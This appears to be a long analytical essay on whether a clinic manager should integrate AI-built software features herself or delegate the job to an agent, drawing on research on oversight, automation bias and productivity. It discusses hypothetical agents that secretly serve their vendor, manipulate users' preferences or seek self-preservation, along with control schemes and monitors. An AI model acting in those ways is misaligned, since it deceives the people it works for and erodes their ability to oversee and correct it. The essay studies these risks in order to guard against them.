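In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. To write his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share such an impression. He also expected systems that learn their own internal structure to outperform systems whose modules people specify, because people don't understand how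 the best systems work.

Ngo then argued that the service that combines the others would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans in order to handle new tasks. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. This would bring back the danger that Drexler had tried to remove by dividing up the work.

If integration is the dangerous role, one answer is to give it to a person. Neither Ngo nor Drexler drew that conclusion. Ngo expected economic pressure to remove people from such roles. A company, for example, would have no reason to keep a chief executive who could not improve on an AI's strategy. He guessed that Drexler would instead build the integrator from smaller bounded services, and that their real disagreement was about how well such a system could compete.

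Drexler argued that a single agent would have to do the same work internally, so it would hide the complexity without reducing it. Engineers already divide design into similar stages, and a component that used resources on other goals would lose out to one that did not. He accepted that no sharp line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that services working together might start behaving like an agent without anyone intending it. He thought people would probably build general agents unless somebody prevented it, but hoped safer services would by then be available to help control them. In 2023 he conceded that language models had weakened part of his case, because one system could evidently have many abilities.

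### Dividing roles instead of abilities

In Drexler's later version, described in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps while independent monitors watch. People guide the process and choose a plan with the critics' help. This arrangement does not need specialised systems, because the same large model could fill every role as long as the system that proposes a plan does not also judge it and carry it out.

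The Bun translation worked somewhat like this, with different agents translating, reviewing and correcting each file. Competition therefore did not rule out separate roles in this case, though Ngo's objection might have suggested it would. The evidence is limited, because Bun is a single project that already had a complete set of tests. Agents also did most of the assembly, so dividing roles is not enough by itself to keep integration human.

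In the comments on Drexler's essay, one reader objected that the process would be too slow to stop a hostile AI and too expensive for many uses, and that there were not enough people to supervise, for example, every microscopic machine in a medical treatment. Another replied that AI models of human preferences could evaluate the plans instead of people, perhaps with 10 to 20 times as much computing for each decision. The first reader had assumed that actual people would answer each query, and withdrew the objection about speed.

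Replacing the manager with a model of her preferences may be good enough for safety, since the model only has to recognise plans that people would find appalling. It is much less adequate when she has not yet worked out what she wants, because using the model's prediction would settle the matter before she had formed a view.

### Keeping the person at the controls

Some later proposals give people more to do. Cyborgism, which alignment researchers proposed in 2023, aimed to make people better at research without giving their decisions to an agent. The researchers used language models trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. A program called Loom displayed many possible continuations as a tree. The user cut off bad branches, extended good ones and added her own words, so she chose and connected text every few sentences.

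Loom suits people who cannot put their goals into words, because they can recognise the sentence they wanted among several. But the proposal relied partly on weaknesses in the models that have since faded. The models of 2023 lost track of long tasks, so the person supplied the persistence that agents now have. One critic objected that nobody knew how to tell whether a person working with a model in this way was still in control. An early user reported that the barrier between the generated text and his own thoughts disappeared. A person in that state still does the integration, but it is hard to say how much of the intent is still their own.

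The essay *What, if not agency?*, in which Abram Demski explains Sahil's ideas, goes further and changes the technology's aim to "co-agency", something almost anyone can step into and do well. This differs from a general agent, which does well almost anywhere people put it. In practice, people would use AI to help them make software that fits their own work. The clinic's manager would reshape her booking screen whenever it annoyed her, without needing to write a specification. One reader worried that such personal programs would be hard to combine.

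Sahil comes close to the tacit-intent argument in a note, saying that people should supply discernment because language models do not live what matters to people and so miss its subtleties. Demski left the note out of the main text because it went beyond what Demski could reconstruct and defend.

The larger plan also depends on AI becoming very useful well before it becomes good at protecting itself and seeking power. Sahil expects this because a machine, unlike an animal, has no built-in concern for the hardware that keeps it running. Demski is most sceptical of this step and sees no reason why highly capable self-preservation should take especially long to develop. One person who replied to the essay, citing Gwern, liked the idea of tools that empower people but in practice often just wanted the AI to do the job.

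Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps people in charge by removing goals from the AI. One part would develop theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also block an agent's actions when it estimated that they were too likely to cause harm. It might estimate for the manager how likely a new rule is to leave patients waiting. It would not choose the rule, so she or an agent would still have to integrate.

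Karnofsky's two steps show that this arrangement is fragile, because programmers who can remove the step that carries out an action can also add it back. A short program could ask a tool for the best action, perform it, report the result and ask again. Most current agents are built roughly this way, with a model that returns text and a program that acts on it. Whether an AI is a tool or an agent therefore depends largely on what people connect it to.

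An agent needs goals, an understanding of the situation, the ability to plan and the means to act in order to act well, but a single system need not supply them all. A doctor who recommends a treatment supplies the understanding and the plan, while the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills. If the clinic's manager hands planning over to an agent, she has to pass on her goals and what she knows about the clinic. She can give the agent the rota and the old emails, but not a goal she hasn't formed. The agent would have to keep checking with her as the goal took shape, no matter who was connecting the features.

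### An obedient agent would still lack information

The tacit-intent argument holds even if nothing is wrong with the AI's goals. Worries about an AI with its own goals would not apply to an agent that did exactly what it was told, never deceived anyone and always stopped when asked. But that agent would still have no answer on whether Ms Ito should pay, because the manager has not decided.

Suppose an agent predicted her wishes perfectly but secretly served the company that sold it. The tacit-intent argument would no longer apply, and the safety problem would be worse, because an agent that can predict exactly what she likes can also predict what will persuade her.

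The two arguments overlap where an AI takes a request literally and causes harm because of what people left unsaid. For example, the patient who asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease did not mention wanting to stay alive. Language models have learned much of this kind of obvious intent, so the overlap is smaller than it was in 2012. Both arguments still support working in small steps, offering several options, and giving the AI no access to the live system until somebody accepts the result.

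In other cases the two arguments conflict. An agent that reads ten years of the manager's letters will understand her better, but will also hold a lot of private information that it could misuse. The arguments also apply to different tasks. Converting the clinic's old records involves almost no choices she cares about, but the agent needs every patient's file to do it. Designing a poster for the waiting room is almost entirely a matter of taste, but a bad poster harms nobody.

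Quality and control may call for different integrators. For quality, the integrator should be the person whose intent is at stake. For control, it should be somebody who understands the system, does not depend on the AI's own account of it, and has the authority to refuse. The clinic's manager is the right person to say whether a reminder sounds kind, but she couldn't tell whether the code behind it sends patients' names to a stranger. A security engineer could find the leak but wouldn't know what she considers kind. A small clinic is unlikely to have one person who meets both requirements.

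Competition is also more likely to make people ignore the control reason than the quality reason. If delegation gives the manager software she dislikes, she has to live with the result herself and can take back some of the decisions. But if a fast, dangerous agent saves her money while putting patients or strangers at risk, much of the harm falls on other people, and she may have no reason to change anything.

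## What oversight does human integration preserve, and what does it lose?

A manager who combines AI-made parts herself has five advantages over one who delegates the whole job. She can see where parts conflict, change the goal midway, refuse one part and keep the rest, limit what each AI knows and can do, and come away understanding the system. Except for the limits on each AI, these advantages help only if she pays attention and knows enough to judge. Working with AI can make both harder.

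### The cancelled appointment under end review

Under end review, an agent delivers the finished appointment system and the manager spends two days trying it out. She books a pretend appointment for the next day, and the reminder arrives on time. She books another, cancels it straight away, and correctly gets no reminder. But the software queues its texts overnight, so it fails only when somebody cancels between the overnight run and two hours before the appointment. Ms Ito cancelled in that period, but the manager has no reason to test it unless she knows about the overnight run.

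Patients would find the fault quickly. If the clinic has 40 appointments a day and patients cancel 5% of them in that window, two people a day will get a reminder for an appointment they have cancelled. The manager would hear about it soon after opening, but only after the mistake had inconvenienced patients.

Under human integration, she has to decide what passes between the cancellations feature and everything else. If she asks who needs to know when a patient cancels, the reminders are an obvious answer, even if she doesn't know how either feature works inside. But integrating only gives her a chance to notice the conflict. By the twentieth of the 28 pairs of features, she might not ask, and might accept an AI's proposal to update the reminders from the diary every night because it sounds reasonable.

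A competent agent would probably fix the reminder anyway, so the late fee is a better argument for involving her. If the agent charges for every same-day cancellation, the system works as designed and passes its tests. Under end review, she may first learn of the rule when Ms Ito complains. If she connects billing to cancellations herself, she has to decide what triggers a charge. Even then, she will consider refilled slots only if she is also thinking about the waiting list.

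She can also change the goal more easily. Suppose after four features she decides receptionists should telephone elderly patients about free slots. She rewrites the description of the waiting list and leaves the reminders alone, whereas an agent working alone would by then have built everything around automatic offers. This advantage shrinks as AI labour gets cheaper, since an agent that can rebuild the system overnight makes late changes almost as easy as early ones. She also has to remember which of the connections she made weeks ago each change might undo.

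She can also refuse a single part, sending back the waiting list and keeping the other seven features. Someone reviewing a finished system has to accept it, reject it, or ask for repairs that might disturb features that already worked. But she can only refuse a part if it is separable from the rest. Once reminders, billing and the waiting list all depend on one live diary, she can hardly refuse the diary without refusing most of the system.

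### Giving each AI little to know and little to do

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege: each program gets only the access it needs for its job. The AI that writes the reminders feature can work with invented appointments, so it doesn't need the real diary or the ability to text anyone. Without that access, an AI that is faulty or serves somebody else's interests can do little harm until the manager connects its work to the clinic. Computers can enforce these limits, so the protection still works when the manager is tired or bored.

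With these limits, she has to catch more conflicts herself, because an AI cannot warn her about clashes with features it has never seen. The limits also stop protecting the clinic once the work is finished, because the reminders feature then has to read the real diary and send real texts.

### Understanding as the main product of programming

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

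Naur thought that programmers with a theory of their program know three things that no document fully records: which part of the program corresponds to which part of the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to fit in a change. They can fit in a change because they see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur believed nobody could write rules for recognising such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face or a tune.

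In one of his two cases, Group A wrote a compiler and Group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, extensive design notes, and Group A's personal advice. In several major instances, Group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Members of Group A spotted these problems at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without Group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

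In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running, and people notice its death only when they want it changed and nobody can respond intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

By this standard, a system that an agent builds alone is dead when it is delivered, because no person has ever held its theory. A manager who integrated the parts would hold some of it. She would know that billing charges no one until it receives a message from the waiting list, and why, but not why the code stores appointments as it does. The part she holds concerns the clinic's affairs, and she needs it to notice when the system no longer suits the clinic. She would need a programmer or an AI for the rest.

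Naur's evidence is thin, consisting of two cases he knew firsthand or heard about from people involved. He also assumed that only people can hold a theory. A current agent can read a large program in minutes, answer questions about it and make changes that fit, even though nobody has written down rules for doing so. Perhaps the program then stays alive as long as the agent is available. But the clinic would depend on the agent to explain its own work, a dependence that people who want control are trying to avoid.

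Naur may also have overestimated how well programmers understand their work. Schwartz (2026), in *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, quotes the engineer Sean Goedecke's view that everyone working in a large enough codebase has an incorrect theory of the program. Goedecke adds that language models make a detailed theory harder to build but let people form a partial one quickly. A fair comparison is therefore between a manager's partial understanding and the partial understanding that software teams actually have.

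### Cognitive debt

In February 2026, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey applied Naur's idea to AI. She used the term "cognitive debt" for the understanding that developers lose when software grows faster than they can follow it (Storey, 2026). The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that hurried code creates later. Cognitive debt is in people's minds rather than in the code, so a team can have clean code and still not know how to change it safely.

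Storey's main example is a student team on an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. This is one anecdote with no comparison group, and student teams had such problems long before AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' experiences, describes research on the subject as growing fast but still fragmented.

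*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds a third kind of debt, intent debt, which builds up when nobody records a system's goals, limits and reasons. Human integration can easily make intent debt worse. A manager who decides the late fee while connecting billing to the waiting list may never write down her reasons. When she leaves, her successor and any AI that maintains the system will have to guess them.

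Storey recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-made change before release, and that teams record why they made it. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype tool in which people build guided paths that link users' needs to design decisions, code and tests. AI can suggest links and flag outdated ones, but people check them and decide what matters. This suggests that a person could also gain understanding by studying a finished system that they did not integrate.

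### What experiments have measured

Of several recent experiments that tested what people understand after working with AI, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing delegation with integration. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small game on a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and they could accept or reject its changes. The others used a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to adapt and combine the snippets or write the code themselves. The students did not know they would later be asked about their code.

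| What the questions tested | Agent edited the code | Student assembled the code |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the elements and functions in it | 70% | 79% |
| Recognising their own code | 59% | 96% |
| Knowing what a piece of code was for | 63% | 86% |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

Students who assembled the code understood it better on three of the four measures. The groups hardly differed on the fourth, which is arguably the most important for oversight, though Balepur and colleagues suggest that its questions may have been too easy. The agent's users produced more accurate games in less time. When everyone then had to extend their game with only the chatbot, the agent's users did about as well as the others because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding.

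*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80% in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. AI cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, but one participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", and screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checking.

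Understanding may not come from assembling code by hand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

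Among the developers with AI, those who retyped its code scored about the same as those who pasted it. Scores varied more with what they asked the AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who relied on it to find their mistakes averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and the two who generated code and then asked about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable may have asked better questions. Still, a clinic manager probably learns little by copying connections from an AI's diagram into her system, but she may learn a lot if she keeps asking why the connections are there.

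Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials totaling 1,222 people in which AI help harmed later unaided work, mostly among those who requested solutions rather than hints. It also describes a supervised trial of 211 people in which access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who had asked for explanations.

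Engineers report gaps in their understanding of AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies worry about reviewing. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. While 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI code by hand, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's effect on the rest of the system, which is what an integrator most needs to judge.

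All of this evidence concerns programmers and code. The clinic's manager will not read code, and nobody seems to have tested whether people like her understand a system better after connecting its features themselves. In a study of 16 people that Oertel and colleagues cite, showing developers a graph of an AI-built project shifted their understanding towards how its components relate. A similar graph might give the manager some of the benefit of integrating without the work.

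### Good parts, bad whole

A part can pass inspection and still have a flaw, accidental or deliberate, that appears only in situations nobody thought to test. Smaller parts are easier to inspect, but the manager can judge only what she can observe. As Yudkowsky pointed out, she also cannot rely on her judgement to evaluate a plan whose consequences nobody can foresee.

Parts that are sound on their own can also do harm together. Suppose the waiting list's texts name the doctor who has a free slot, and the clinic's website lists each doctor's specialty. Patients like both features, and a privacy officer reviewing either one alone would find nothing wrong. But if one doctor treats only addiction, anyone who sees that doctor's name in a text on a patient's phone can look up why the patient attends.

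### Trusting the machine too much

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a more advanced automated system can make its human operators' contribution more important while leaving them less prepared to make it. Designers of automated factories and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. They also ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and operators who seldom run the process by hand lose the skill to do so. Operators therefore have to step in when the situation is most unusual, with less practice than before.

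Unlike monitoring, integration gives the manager something to do, and she will get better at connecting features with practice. But if AI proposes sensible connections nearly every time, her work turns into approving proposals, and Bainbridge's problem returns.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

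Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly. In medicine more broadly, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice, a much smaller effect than in the mammography study. The bias probably varies a great deal with the task and with how the computer presents its advice.

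The problem gets worse when AI performs well. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schwartz quotes, admitted in May 2026 that he no longer reviewed every line of code that agents wrote, even for important software. He worried that each success raises the risk of trusting an agent at the wrong moment. But checking less is sensible when errors are rare and easy to fix. It counts as bias only if people check less than the stakes justify.

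The manager could protect herself by writing down what a cancellation should trigger before she looks at any proposal. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, measures that make people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance, although people disliked them. Such measures help least when the manager has not made up her mind, because she has nothing to write down.

### Who decides, and who gets the blame

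A person can keep the right to decide while somebody else makes the decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

Applied to the clinic, a simple version of their model works as follows. The manager has formal authority. With probability E, she learns enough about her options to pick the best one, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she approves whatever the AI proposes. The AI has a proposal with probability e, and it is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can expect

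EB + (1 − E)eαB

If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, she makes 20% of the decisions herself and approves the AI's choice in another 72%, although her signature is on all of them. In the remaining 8%, neither she nor the AI has anything to suggest.

The model also gives a reason why her effort may fall. Learning more about her options is worth B(1 − eα) per unit of E, which is 0.37B when e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. If a better AI always has a proposal (e = 1) and α rises to 0.95, the value falls to 0.05B. A sensible manager will then put less effort into learning about her options, so real authority moves to the AI without anyone deciding to transfer it.

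This may be fine if the AI's proposals really are that good for her. But the calculation assumes that she knows α, and she may be estimating it from proposals that look better than they are. She also chooses only from what the AI shows her. If it offers three versions of the billing feature and all three charge for same-day cancellations, the AI has effectively decided that the clinic will charge, whichever one she picks. The AI need not intend this, since it may have copied the fee from other clinics.

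When such a system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the public criticism fell on the operators and pilots, although confusing automated systems had contributed to both accidents.

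The survey that Kerner reports suggests that software companies could repeat this. When asked who is accountable if one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system releases it, 48% of respondents named the person who had requested the change and 14% named the person who had approved it. A human integrator is even easier to blame, because she has approved every part. Blaming her would be fair only if she had the time and information to find the fault, and the power to refuse the part.

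### How obedient AI could still erode control

People might lose control even if AI always did what they intended. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that most safety research treats human intentions as fixed, although they have causes and AI can become one of them. A system that aims to satisfy people can change their wishes into ones that are easier to satisfy, rather than change the world to suit the wishes they already have. It may do this without lying, seeking power or disobeying anyone.

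At the clinic, an agent might learn which drafts the manager accepts and show her more like them. She accepts those too, and after a year she no longer considers options such as having receptionists telephone patients, even though every step followed her intentions. Mitelut and colleagues note that people can feel in control of an action that something else caused, so the manager's sense of being in charge is poor evidence that she is.

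In simulations, AI agents changed people's goals drastically even when the agents' influence was a tenth to a hundredth as strong as other influences. Because the computer models are simple, they show that this effect is possible but not how common it is. Colleagues, advertisers and older software also shape people's wishes, so the argument needs evidence that AI narrows people's choices more than these do.

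The proposed remedy is for AI to treat preserving human agency as a goal in its own right. Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems would increasingly have to judge whether human agency was being preserved, because people could not predict the long-term effects of a superhuman system's actions. The remedy would therefore leave AI with yet another judgement to make. Human integration keeps the manager practised in choosing, but it would protect her better if some of the options came from colleagues, patients or a rival AI.

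### The Coast Guard gives integration away

The US Coast Guard once delegated integration on a large scale and then took it back. In June 2002, it gave a contract to Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The programme, called Deepwater, was to replace or modernise the Coast Guard's ships, aircraft and communications. GAO's *Contract Management* (2004), a report by congressional auditors, put the expected cost at $17 billion over 30 years. The Coast Guard described its missions, and the contractor was responsible for working out which ships, aircraft and equipment would make up an integrated system and for delivering it.

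In early 2003, a GAO official told a Senate subcommittee that the Coast Guard's planning was among the best of any federal agency GAO had evaluated, according to Route Fifty's *Coast Guard's Deepwater is afloat, GAO says* (2003). A year later, GAO found that the Coast Guard had not effectively put in place what it needed to oversee the contractor. The joint teams it mainly relied on for oversight were struggling to work together. The Coast Guard still rated the contractor's first year at 87%, which earned the contractor $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus.

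The failures became public with a plan to lengthen old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The contractor delivered eight, their hulls buckled, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard took all eight out of service after spending nearly $100 million. The National Security Cutter, a much larger new ship, also had problems. In January 2007, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the Coast Guard's own engineers had raised concerns about its structure in December 2002, but the Coast Guard had authorised production in 2004.

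The Coast Guard could no longer tell whether the contractor's combination of ships and aircraft was better than the alternatives, because the contractor had done the comparing. It also had trouble judging whether it was paying a fair price, since the contractor chose the suppliers and the two parent companies did much of the work. Its engineers could still judge whether a hull was strong enough, but they could only advise. They were in the opposite position to the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has authority but lacks information.

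In April 2007, the head of the Coast Guard acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work, as GAO's *Coast Guard* records. The Coast Guard announced that it would take over as lead integrator and invite competing bids for individual ships and aircraft. But Washington Technology's *GAO* (2007) reported that it lacked procurement staff and would keep using the contractor for some functions. By June 2008, Congress had provided more than $4 billion, and GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008) found that management and oversight had improved but called the outcome "still uncertain". In 2009, GAO was still examining the Coast Guard's efforts to build a workforce for the job.

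The programme still had other problems after the Coast Guard took integration back. The Coast Guard set a new budget of $24.2 billion in 2007, and by 2011 GAO estimated that the cost could reach $29.3 billion. The case shows that an organisation can prepare carefully, keep the formal right to refuse, and still find that it lacks the staff and knowledge to use that right. It does not prove that the Coast Guard would have done better by integrating from the start, because nobody ran the same programme both ways.

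The comparison with AI is limited in several ways. The contractor's owners stood to profit from choosing their own products, whereas an AI agent has no such interest unless its developer gave it one or training produced one by accident. Shipbuilding is slow and hard to reverse, while an agent can rebuild the clinic's software in a day and the manager can test it on invented patients. The Coast Guard could also hire engineers, call in auditors and question the contractor's executives under oath. The manager can question her agent as often as she likes, but she may have no independent way to check its answers. The Coast Guard was also recovering expertise it once had, while a manager who has never designed software would have to acquire it for the first time.

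## When is human integration worth its cost, and what lies between it and full delegation?

Keeping the integration step takes the clinic manager's time, and that time becomes a larger share of the project as agents speed up everything else. She could do only part of the integration, leaving most of the assembly to an agent and keeping the decisions that depend on her.

### What the manager's time costs

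In the earlier example, the clinic's system took 180 hours to program and 20 to integrate, so integration was 10% of the work. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as a formula:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the work that stays at human speed, and k is how many times faster agents do the rest. If s is 0.1 and k is 10, the project goes 1/(0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3 times as fast and takes 38 hours instead of 200. The manager's 20 hours stay the same no matter how fast the agents become, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

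Now suppose she spends only 5 of her 20 hours deciding how features connect, and an agent can do the other 15 hours of integration ten times faster.

| Who integrates | Total hours | Speed-up | Limit with ever faster agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 38 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| The agent, but the manager decides the connections | 24.5 | 8.2 times | 40 times |
| The agent | 20 | 10 times | None |

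With these numbers, full delegation saves 18 hours compared with human integration, and the middle arrangement saves 13.5. The 10% and the 5 hours are assumptions, and her share could be larger if cheap AI labour gives her more drafts to compare.

Hours of work also differ from calendar time. She could shorten the project by connecting finished features while agents build the others. But if she can spare only five hours a week, her 20 hours of work will take a month, while the agents could finish their 18 hours in a day.

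### Human speed or the quality of the work?

Several large studies of programmers have found that AI increases the amount of code much more than the number of finished products, or that it produces code faster than people can check it. These studies cover all the human work around coding, including review and product decisions, so they don't measure integration separately.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. Because developers started using AI at different times, the study could compare each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from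 21.2 a month to 44.3. Individual developers' use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, and the study could not determine how much of it was due to AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra load by approving more pull requests without comment.

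At this company the limit seems to have been mostly human speed. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance, but they did not need more rounds of revision, and developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. These measures would miss code that works today but will be hard to change next year. The company also reached its target partly by having people review less, which moved it towards full delegation.

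Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately by the time of the study. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, saved 180% more batches of code changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

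Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code is of little use without human effort at later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily AI's output can replace human effort. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human effort, and higher numbers mean that one can replace the other more easily. If the two inputs start out equal and count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

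output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI's output and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even unlimited A raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same kind of formula with an elasticity of 0.5, and would allow output to rise by 33% and 100% in these two cases. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how severe a bottleneck the estimate implies.

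The figures do not prove that human slowness is the cause. Agents may write longer code than necessary, and a developer may have no reason to publish more often. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the additional apps were poor or people take time to find good ones, and the data do not show which.

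For a preliminary version of their paper, the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. In a post about the research, they explain that they count a company as having adopted AI once it starts using a business licence for either of two coding tools, and that they compare productivity month by month. According to Jellyfish, which supplied the data, coding got faster and quality did not seem to suffer, but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly. That points towards human bottlenecks such as design decisions and coordination, though Jellyfish also suggests that engineers may have spent the saved time on testing, or that cautious companies may have given AI only minor work.

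People spend time reviewing code partly because they can't rely on it, so human speed is hard to separate from the quality of AI's work. If agents made fewer mistakes, a company could review less without taking more risk, and some of the human share in Amdahl's law would shrink. The time the manager needs to work out what she wants would shrink less, because it depends on her rather than on how many bugs the agents leave.

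### How much people already hand over

People who use coding agents tend to stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users turned off these requests in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose with experience. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account of the same research, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong, although some probably just turned off a setting they disliked.

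When people are asked to approve each action, they rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. To test their attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

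Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the difference between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of small requests. The clinic's manager would probably do better making twenty decisions about how her system works than approving two hundred actions.

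Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So most users already work between human integration and full delegation.

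People now delegate some long jobs. In a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about a quarter had given it at least one job that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

OpenAI said in September 2026 that several of its internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers' problems because agents now handled much of that work (Fortune, 2026). But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. People also still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy systems.

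### Rough drafts, test runs and check-ins

Petridis and colleagues studied 16 engineers, designers and researchers with long experience of AI tools. Each participant spent five minutes thinking of complex projects and chose one. They then spent 20 minutes describing it to a colleague in writing and 20 minutes describing it to an AI, in varying order. Their projects included planning a home renovation and designing a musical instrument controlled by gestures. Afterwards, they explained in interviews why their two descriptions differed.

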